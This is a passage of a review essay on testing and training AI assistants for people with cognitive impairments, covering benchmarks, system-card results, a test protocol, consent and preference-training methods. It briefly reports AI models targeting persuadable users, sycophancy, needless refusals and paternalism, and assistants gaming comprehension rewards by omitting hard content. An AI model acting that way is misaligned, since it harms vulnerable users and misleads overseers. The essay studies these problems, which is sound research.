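The closest large test, *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concerns older adults. It lists 50 types of risk, including manipulation that exploits cognitive decline. The researchers wrote 500 risky requests, used a model to generate thousands more, and tested ten assistants on 500 requests from the combined set. To pass, an answer had to mention the age-related risk and avoid helping with the dangerous version of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 89.8% of the time, GPT-5.1 56.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45.0%.

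These pass rates exaggerate how often the assistants were dangerous. GPT-5.1 failed on 43.8% of requests, but on 30.2% it missed only one of the two requirements. Some of those answers may have offered a safe plan without mentioning age. The standard can also reward paternalism. Fan and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, which is risky at any age. A fit 70-year-old might reasonably prefer a warning about the darkness and the ladder that doesn't mention age.

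A test can also be about dementia without covering users who have it. *ADRD-Bench* (2026) takes 1,352 questions about Alzheimer's disease and related dementias from earlier tests and adds 149 new ones about caregiving. A model could answer all of them correctly and still write a reply that someone with dementia can't follow.

| Source | Who or what it concerns | How it covers cognitive impairment |
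|---|---|---|
| Kempermann and colleagues | Invented people seeking advice | Possible part of a profile, without a separate score |
| Fan and colleagues | Older adults | Among the risk types |
| Panda and colleagues (*AccessEval*) | Questions that mention a disability | Some questions mention cognitive disorders |
| *ADRD-Bench* | Knowledge of dementia and caregiving | As a subject, not a trait of the user |
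| Badawi and colleagues | Counseling clients | Not a focus |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated psychiatric patients | Not a focus |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated patients for training clinicians | Main focus, but not a test of assistants |

None of these tests measures what people with known cognitive impairments understand or do after using an assistant.

Laboratories publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed results on tests that include user wellbeing. The model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these by changing the standing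 instructions on claude.ai. A month later, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to its predecessor on user wellbeing and child safety.

In October 2025 OpenAI created tests for mental health and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its safety evaluations for its August 2026 models still included mental health, which OpenAI names in the card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and that it applies age limits more consistently for users under 18.

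These categories may include some users with cognitive impairments. A test of user wellbeing could include a woman with dementia, but a score for the whole category wouldn't show whether the assistant had wrongly agreed that she had taken her tablet. Laboratories could report results for such users separately in their existing system cards.

They should also test the product people use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that recent mental-health tests question models directly, without the instructions and engagement goals that a companion product adds. Testing only the underlying models would have missed that Anthropic's instructions made its model safer and that Meta's persona probably made Billie more dangerous.

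### A protocol

Researchers have tried several of the methods below on assistants, including matched conversations, sustained pressure and paired requests to detect needless refusals. Comprehension questions have worked with readers who have intellectual disabilities. Teach-back, delayed rechecks and the protocol as a whole are proposals that seem not to have been tested on AI assistants with users who have cognitive impairments.

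**Matched conversations** keep the request the same and change only the cue that the user may have a cognitive impairment. A tester could ask about a rent increase with no cue, then repeat the question with one cue at a time: a request for short sentences, a stated diagnosis, halting sentences, or a saved note about memory loss. A test without such cues can miss targeted harm like that in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

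Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs. In 30 pairs only the version with the cue gets a harmful answer, and in 10 only the version without it does. The cue raises the rate of harmful answers by (30 - 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points. If the cue made no difference, a split at least this uneven among those 40 pairs would happen by chance only about twice in 1,000 tests.

Testers should compare results by subject as well. When Wang and Hu labeled an AI as a specialist in mathematics or law, the label barely changed one model's reliance on average, but it raised reliance by 13.3 points when it matched the subject of the question. Similarly, a note about dementia might improve answers about medicines and worsen answers about money, leaving the average unchanged.

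Testers should apply pressure as both users and carers. Tang and colleagues' results suggest continuing for at least 25 turns, because some models give in only late. The pressure should include plain repetition and distress as well as clever arguments. For carers, testers could extend Kolb's method with pairs of requests. For example, a daughter asks for help with a care home form, and her father has chosen the home in one version but has said he wants to stay in his own house in the other. The pair would catch assistants that refuse both requests, which makes them useless to carers, and assistants that help with both without regard to his wishes. This paired test is a new proposal.

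Testers should count **needless refusals** separately, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass a test that only counts harmful answers. Fan and colleagues created a safe version of every unsafe request by removing the risky part and keeping the topic. Testers could run those safe versions with and without a cue that the user has a cognitive impairment. They should also count answers that leave out an option or send an adult to a carer without good reason, since a count of refusals could miss them.

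Testing **comprehension** requires real people. Given Säuberli and colleagues' results, researchers should rely on questions rather than ratings. They should ask about consequences, such as what someone would do at midnight after taking eight painkillers. With teach-back, the person then explains the assistant's answer in their own words, and the researcher treats any mistake as a fault in the assistant's explanation. People with aphasia may need to point or act out the steps, because otherwise the test would measure their speech instead of their comprehension.

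**Delayed rechecks** test whether a choice lasts by asking the user again a day later, with neutral wording and the options in a different order. A comparison group should get the same information from a leaflet or a person, because some people change their minds even without an assistant. If 20% of that group and 35% of the assistant's users choose differently the next day, the assistant may account for the extra 15 percentage points. Someone with dementia may have forgotten the whole conversation, so the researcher should first remind them of the options. Small real choices, such as how to spend a voucher, would work better than imaginary ones, and a mistake would do little harm.

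Researchers should recruit and pay people with intellectual disabilities, dementia, brain injuries and aphasia, and report results for each group separately. If a problem affects one person in ten, a study of five people has a 41% chance of including anyone affected, and a study of 30 has a 96% chance. Participants should also help choose the tasks and decide what counts as a bad answer. Researchers shouldn't expose participants to advice that could injure them. They can use simulated users to look for dangerous answers, then study understanding and persuasion in real people on safer subjects.

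The developer also needs to separate finding failures from estimating how often they occur. For mental health, OpenAI uses live measurements to track how common a risk is, and deliberately difficult, often very long conversations to test something closer to the worst case. Even if 100 independent conversations with affected users produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be about 3%.

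### Consent that participants can use

Recruiting people who tend to say yes is a problem because they may also say yes to the study. The consent script by Fisher and colleagues, which includes checks of understanding, is a good starting point. A researcher could explain in plain language that the person will talk to a computer program that may be wrong, and say who will see the conversation. They could then ask, "What can you do if you want to stop?"

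The Easy Read trials suggest that simple wording alone may not be enough to help people decide whether to consent. Participants may also need pictures, a demonstration, a familiar place or a supporter they choose. The supporter can help them communicate but shouldn't answer for them. If someone still can't consent after this help, the researcher has to follow local law. Even if a relative approves, that shouldn't override signs that the person wants to leave.

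Payment can pressure people to continue if they think they will lose it by stopping. Researchers can pay at the start of each session and offer real alternatives: "Do you want to carry on, have a break or go home? You keep the money." They should ask again at every session, because someone with dementia may not remember agreeing and someone with a brain injury may be more tired than last time. These adaptations are based on research about consent and acquiescence, but their effect in AI studies is untested.

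## Training changes and the evidence for each

The most direct way to make an assistant suit people with cognitive impairments is to ask them which answers they prefer and train on their choices. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) did this for German text simplification with people who have intellectual disabilities. The results were disappointing, for reasons that also affect most of the alternatives.

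### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In the classic method, the ideal assistant multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales. Rearranging that rule gives the reward implied by any change in an answer's probability:

reward = β × log(new probability / original probability) + constant

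The constant is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. DPO puts the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimizes this penalty across all pairs:

penalty = -log(1 / (1 + exp(-β × (change in chosen - change in rejected))))

Here "change" means log(new probability / original probability). Gao and colleagues set β at 0.1. Before training, both changes are zero, so the penalty is 0.69. If both answers are 20 words long, and training makes each word of the chosen answer 10% more likely and each word of the rejected answer 10% less likely, the penalty falls to 0.51. If the same person picks the other answer next week, the formula pushes the model in the opposite direction.

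### How the researchers built the pairs

Gao and colleagues trained four open models of seven or eight billion parameters on 3,600 sentences from Austrian news that professionals had simplified, and kept three. These three then generated 20 simplifications each for 8,000 other sentences. Thirteen proficient German speakers with a background in computational linguistics paired versions that were faithful to the original but simplified it differently. This produced 3,037 pairs, the core of a public dataset called HF4ATS.

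Fifteen adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities judged pairs of simplified sentences on tablets, with a coordinator in the room. They saw two simplifications of the same sentence, but not the original, and pressed a button marked "I understand this text better" under one of them. Four experts in text simplification judged the pairs separately, and two of them could see the original. The researchers trained and tested on 3,009 pairs that both groups had judged.

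To measure how consistently each person chose, they included repeated pairs, aiming for 40 to 45 per person. Cohen's kappa is 1 if someone always makes the same choice again and about 0 if their choices match no more often than chance. The experts scored between 0.38 and 0.76. The ten target readers with usable data scored between -0.05 and 0.30, averaging 0.07. Agreement among target readers was also close to zero, while the experts agreed with each other moderately.

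### Whether training helped

The researchers trained separate versions of each model on each group's choices and tested them in two ways. They checked how often a model's implied rewards ranked the preferred text higher in pairs it hadn't trained on. They also asked four people from each group to compare new simplifications from before and after DPO, with 50 pairs per model. The results, in percent, were:

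| Model | Target readers' choices predicted | Target readers preferring the DPO version | Experts' choices predicted | Experts preferring the DPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | 52.1 | 44.5 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51.5 | 39.5 | 61.0 | 50.0 |
| LeoLM-Mistral | 43.8 | 47.0 | 61.2 | 55.0 |

The preference columns are averages of the four evaluators' individual scores. Guessing would give 50% in every column, so the models learned something about the experts' preferences but almost nothing about the target readers'. The experts as a group significantly preferred one expert-trained model, and a second when one dissenting expert was left out. No model trained on target readers' choices was significantly preferred by the target readers as a group, and three of the four leaned toward the versions from before DPO. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of personalization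 can work for both individuals and groups, but the only support among target readers is one person who preferred two of the three new models.

Expert judgments weren't a good substitute either. Models trained on the experts' choices correctly predicted the choices of the four most consistent target readers about half the time.

The output of all six new models scored as more readable on a German readability formula, but it also moved further from the meaning of the professional simplifications, according to an automatic measure. Readability scores alone would not have revealed this change in meaning. Nobody tested whether readers understood the new texts better.

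### What inconsistent choices mean

The low agreement doesn't show that people with intellectual disabilities have no preferences. Some pairs were so similar that participants had trouble choosing. The texts were placed in random order, but participants chose the left-hand one only 37% of the time, compared with 47% for the experts. Some choices therefore reflected a text's position on the screen, perhaps because participants favored the one they had read last.

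Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, separate four things a rating can be: an answer from someone with no opinion, an opinion formed on the spot, a product of a faulty task, or a genuine preference. Each needs a different response. If a rater habitually chooses the right-hand text, the task is at fault, so it makes sense to redesign the screen, for instance by showing one text at a time, rather than drop the rater.

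Ordinary raters are inconsistent too. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, raters scored how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. A rater's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained little of this. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, because those raters tended to see less harm. Filtering for consistency can therefore change whose views count, and in the German study it would have removed most of the people whose views the researchers wanted.

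Keeping everyone means collecting more judgments, and a simple model can estimate how many more. Suppose each pair has one text that suits the person better, and the person picks it with the same probability p each time. Kappa is then (2p - 1)². The target readers' average of 0.07 implies that p is about 0.63, and the experts' average of 0.57 implies about 0.88. A majority vote over about 19 repeated judgments from a typical target reader would be needed to match one judgment from a typical expert. At the speeds recorded in the final evaluation, the target reader would need 19 minutes and the expert 20 seconds. The estimate is very rough, since each kappa rests on only about 40 pairs and a habit of choosing one side breaks the assumption that p is constant.

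Using only the four most self-consistent target readers raised the prediction rates to 61% for Llama 3.1 and 58% for LeoLM-Mistral, though the test pairs changed too. Gao and colleagues also suggest switching to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a judgment of one text at a time. That would halve the reading, but someone who tends to say yes may approve every text, which they couldn't do when choosing between two.

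### Models conditioned on the user or group

If people with cognitive impairments do want something different, one remedy is to give the reward model information about who is judging. The model can take a user's identity and past choices as input, or infer a hidden variable from a few of the user's comparisons. The same two answers can then get different scores for different people.

Personalized reward models can still favor the majority. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found this on a benchmark of constructed users, treating the 15% with the least common preferences as the minority. An ordinary reward model predicted 88% of the majority's choices and 57% of the minority's. Three existing personalized models predicted 34%, 50% and 70% of the minority's choices, so two of them did worse than the ordinary model, which did not use any information about the user. Most of the training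 data still came from users with common preferences.

Zhao and colleagues' own method first trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate whichever specialist fits each example. The single model reached 75% for the minority and 91% for the majority. It doesn't need a group label, but it still uses the person's identity and history. A specialist trained further on minority data alone reached 87% for that group, so the single model gives up part of the possible gain.

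The best evidence from human ratings comes from Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), who tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees. The method, described in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, chooses answers by group and learns from one comparison per person, even if the groups overlap. Their measure divides the satisfaction a group would get from its best single fixed choice by the satisfaction it actually gets, so 1 means no loss. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 with a standard method that ignores groups and 1.08 with theirs, which correspond to about 78% and 93% of the satisfaction from the best fixed choice.

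The method requires knowing which groups each person belongs to, both during training and in use. Its error guarantee for a group depends on how many of that group's members take part, so to get the same guarantee, a group that is 1% of users needs 50 times as many participants overall as a group that is half of them. A tenant may also not know whether she has understood a letter, so her feedback may be less reliable than that of coffee drinkers, who know at once whether they like the coffee.

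### Protecting the worst-served group

Developers can instead train an assistant for the best result for whichever group does worst, rather than the best average. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a short proof that this can change which version of an assistant training favors. Suppose one version is better than another for the majority by some amount and worse for the minority by the same amount. If the minority is 5% of users, the average rises by 90% of that amount, so training for the average favors the first version. Training for the worst-off group favors the second if the minority is the worst-off group.

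Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) built this into DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Their method adds a group label to each request and gives each group a weight that grows as its penalties build up. In a simplified example, two groups start with equal weight and have penalties of 0.4 and 0.9. One update with a step size of 1 moves their weights to 38% and 62%. On survey data about global opinions, the method substantially improved results for the worst-performing groups.

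*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) includes an experiment similar to the problem of the long rent letter. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. An assistant trained on a single reward model wrote positive reviews but ignored the preference for short ones. An assistant trained for the worst-off group wrote reviews that were both positive and short, which shows that both groups' preferences could be met at once.

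A larger test, with GPT-4 playing the raters, showed a smaller effect. On one dataset, the minority raters preferred the assistant trained for the worst-off group to an untuned model 60% of the time. They preferred an assistant trained on a ten-to-one mix of raters to the untuned model 45% of the time, and one trained on an even mix 52% of the time. The assistant trained for the worst-off group apparently also had an even mix, so it is fairer to compare its 60% with the 52%.

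Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group may be too conservative and lower average performance. Noisy choices are another problem because they raise a group's penalty. If a group picks its better text only 63% of the time, even a perfect model has an average penalty of 0.66 for that group, compared with 0.37 for experts who do so 88% of the time. The method would therefore keep treating the target readers as badly served and keep training on their noisy choices. Comparing each group's penalty with the lowest it could reach would be better, but estimating that minimum requires repeated judgments.

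### Feedback after the consequences

A man who believes a letter promises him a refund may give the assistant's cheerful explanation a 9 out of 10. Three weeks later, when no money has come, he might give it a 2. Training on the later rating would reward the assistant for mentioning that the refund wasn't certain.

The evidence for collecting ratings later is mostly indirect. The simulation by Williams and colleagues did not include the harmful effects of skipping medicine, and later ratings would have helped there only if they reflected the real consequences.

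People with memory problems may not connect an outcome with advice from weeks before. The developer could instead ask a factual question, such as "Did you get the money?", and link the reply to the earlier advice. But the people worst affected may also be the least likely to answer. Someone who has fallen behind on rent and lost their phone, for example, drops out of the data. Following people for weeks also means keeping a record of their problems. A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by having a model simulate the outcome and showing it to a rater before they judge the assistant's advice, but the rating is only as good as the simulation.

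### Rewards for comprehension

Training could also reward answers that people understand instead of answers they like. Readers with cognitive impairments would answer questions about a text. The developer would then train a model to predict how many they get right, and use that prediction as the reward. Säuberli and colleagues compared measures of comprehension and found that questions of this kind were the most reliable for readers with intellectual disabilities. No one seems to have used them to train an assistant for these users.

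The questions should come from the original document. If they come from the simplified version, the assistant can raise its score by deleting whatever is difficult. Questions from the original would penalize such deletions. For example, leaving out a dose limit would lead to a wrong answer about whether to take another dose at midnight.

The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. If readers get 48% of questions right with one version of a text and 58% with another, a researcher needs about 390 answers for each version, or nearly 100 readers answering four questions each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Säuberli and colleagues had 18 readers with intellectual disabilities. A reward model could learn from many texts at once, so it wouldn't need 100 readers for each, but its score for any one text would be uncertain.

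An assistant might also learn to prepare readers only for the test questions. If those usually ask for dates and amounts, it could put them in the first line and explain everything else badly. And a reader who can say when the rent goes up may still be unable to decide whether to challenge the increase.

### Limits on raw user feedback

A developer can give thumbs-up ratings less weight, use them only to find problems, or leave them out of training. There is fairly good evidence that relying heavily on them is risky, both from a real product, the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, and from a simulation in which a model targeted persuadable users. The evidence that any particular limit prevents harm is much weaker, since filters and added safety data often failed in that simulation.

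A limit on the weight given to user feedback may be safe on average but not for everyone. In the earlier invented example, user feedback favored flattery by three points, and flattery scored higher overall once feedback had more than 25% of the weight. For a user whose feedback favors flattery by 4.3 points, that threshold drops to about 19%. A 20% cap would therefore protect the first user but not the second.

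Dropping user feedback would remove one of the few ways users with cognitive impairments can influence training. It seems a reasonable compromise to use their complaints to decide what to investigate, without rewarding the assistant for their approval.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down how an assistant should behave and have a model judge answers against the text. Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025) show in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* that this can work well for style. They wrote guidelines for several kinds of simplification, such as replacing hard words while leaving the sentence structure alone. Four models wrote candidate texts, and one of them also picked the best and worst candidates under the guidelines. For single sentences, this produced 7,000 training examples per guideline without human raters. Small open models trained on these choices matched or beat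 GPT-5 on automatic measures.

The guidelines were for second-language learners, who are only a proxy for people with cognitive impairments, and the automatic measures can't show whether anyone learned or understood more. A similar judge could still apply a rule such as "never drop a limit, a deadline or a way to refuse" by comparing the answer with the original, but that comparison can't show whether a person with dementia would understand the answer.

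Large developers already use broader principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train Claude, mostly explains the reasons for good conduct and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and not to encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. In a comparable document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic. Both ideas apply to users with cognitive impairments, but their general wording leaves much to the model's judgment. An assistant told to protect someone's wellbeing might warn a woman about lending money and then help her, or refuse to help because she mentioned a learning disability. A principle written for these users would have to rule out such refusals as clearly as it rules out flattery. No published experiment seems to test whether either document changes how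 assistants treat people with cognitive impairments.

### The profiling problem

An assistant that adapts to someone's impairment has to learn about it, and what it learns could also help a company or a scammer exploit that person. For example, a record that a man forgets conversations is as useful for selling him the same subscription twice as it is for repeating an appointment time.

Gao and colleagues trained on the group's choices as a whole instead of building individual profiles, because they consider profiling people with intellectual disabilities unethical and say that many jurisdictions prohibit it. This protects privacy, but it assumes that one style suits the whole group, although their participants hardly agreed with each other.

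The problem remains even when the data leaves out diagnoses. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a family of methods that infer a hidden variable from a few of a user's choices, without identity or demographic data. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains the assistant itself to behave differently depending on such a variable. If a user likes short sentences and rarely objects, a number that summarizes those habits may work much like the label "easily persuaded", but nobody reading the database would recognize it. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a favorite color was enough for the assistant to target people.

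Researchers can protect raters' privacy by training on feedback that isn't linked to individual raters. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) develops personalization from such feedback, though for control tasks rather than chat. This doesn't protect the privacy of users, because the finished system still has to infer their preferences.

Automatic detection also makes many mistakes when few users have the impairments it looks for. As a made-up example, suppose 5% of users have an impairment that matters for how an assistant should write, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Of 1,000 users, it flags 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, and misses ten who have an impairment. About seven in ten of the people it flags therefore have no such impairment. Giving them shorter sentences is a small nuisance, but blocking them from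 changing a reminder is a more serious error.

Settings that users choose spare the assistant from secretly guessing what they need, and can record a need, such as "one step at a time", without a diagnosis. But people have to find the settings and know what to ask for, which the students in Madrid mostly didn't. An assistant could offer everyone the choice, for example by showing a long and a short version of the same answer and asking which style to use from now on. Someone who tends to agree might accept a style that doesn't suit them, so the setting should be easy to change and the assistant should ask again later.

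Saved preferences can also conflict with what a user needs now. *Beyond Preference Following* (Ji, Sun and Lu, 2026) tested three models on 64 rewriting tasks in which a stored preference sometimes conflicted with the current request. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about equally well when the two could be reconciled. When following the preference meant breaking a task requirement, DeepSeek followed the preference and failed the task in at least 9.9% of cases, while GPT had no confirmed failures of this kind. If a user has saved a preference for short answers, an assistant that fails this way could omit the dose limit when rewriting a medicine label. The assistant should always include the limit and use the preference only to decide how to present it.

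User-chosen settings therefore seem the better default. Detection is easier to justify within a single conversation, where an assistant notices that someone seems lost, offers to explain differently, and keeps no record of why. A company that does store information about impairments should keep it out of advertising and out of any training that rewards user approval.

### The options compared

The table ranks the training changes by the strength of the evidence about their effects, not by how promising they are. The top option has the most direct evidence, which shows no benefit.

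| Training change | Strongest evidence | Tested with people who have cognitive impairments? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on these users' own preferences | Gao and colleagues: no significant benefit for readers with intellectual disabilities | Yes | Choices are inconsistent and slow to collect |
| Limits on raw user feedback | A withdrawn ChatGPT update and a simulation show the risk, but not that a limit removes it | Never | Can silence users who have little other influence |
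| Reward models or assistants conditioned on the user or group | Brodkey and colleagues: human coffee ratings; Zhao and colleagues: constructed users | Never | Needs information about the user |
| Protecting the worst-served group | Ramesh and colleagues: opinion data; *MaxMin-RLHF*: simulated raters | Never | Needs group labels and can chase noise |
| Written principles | Wu and colleagues: automatic measures of simplified text | Never | A judge can't tell whether the user understood |
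| Rewards for comprehension | Säuberli and colleagues: comprehension questions worked as a measure | Only the measure, never the training | Needs many readers and may teach to the test |
| Feedback after the consequences | Indirect: a simulation in which early ratings missed the harm | Never | People may forget the advice or drop out |
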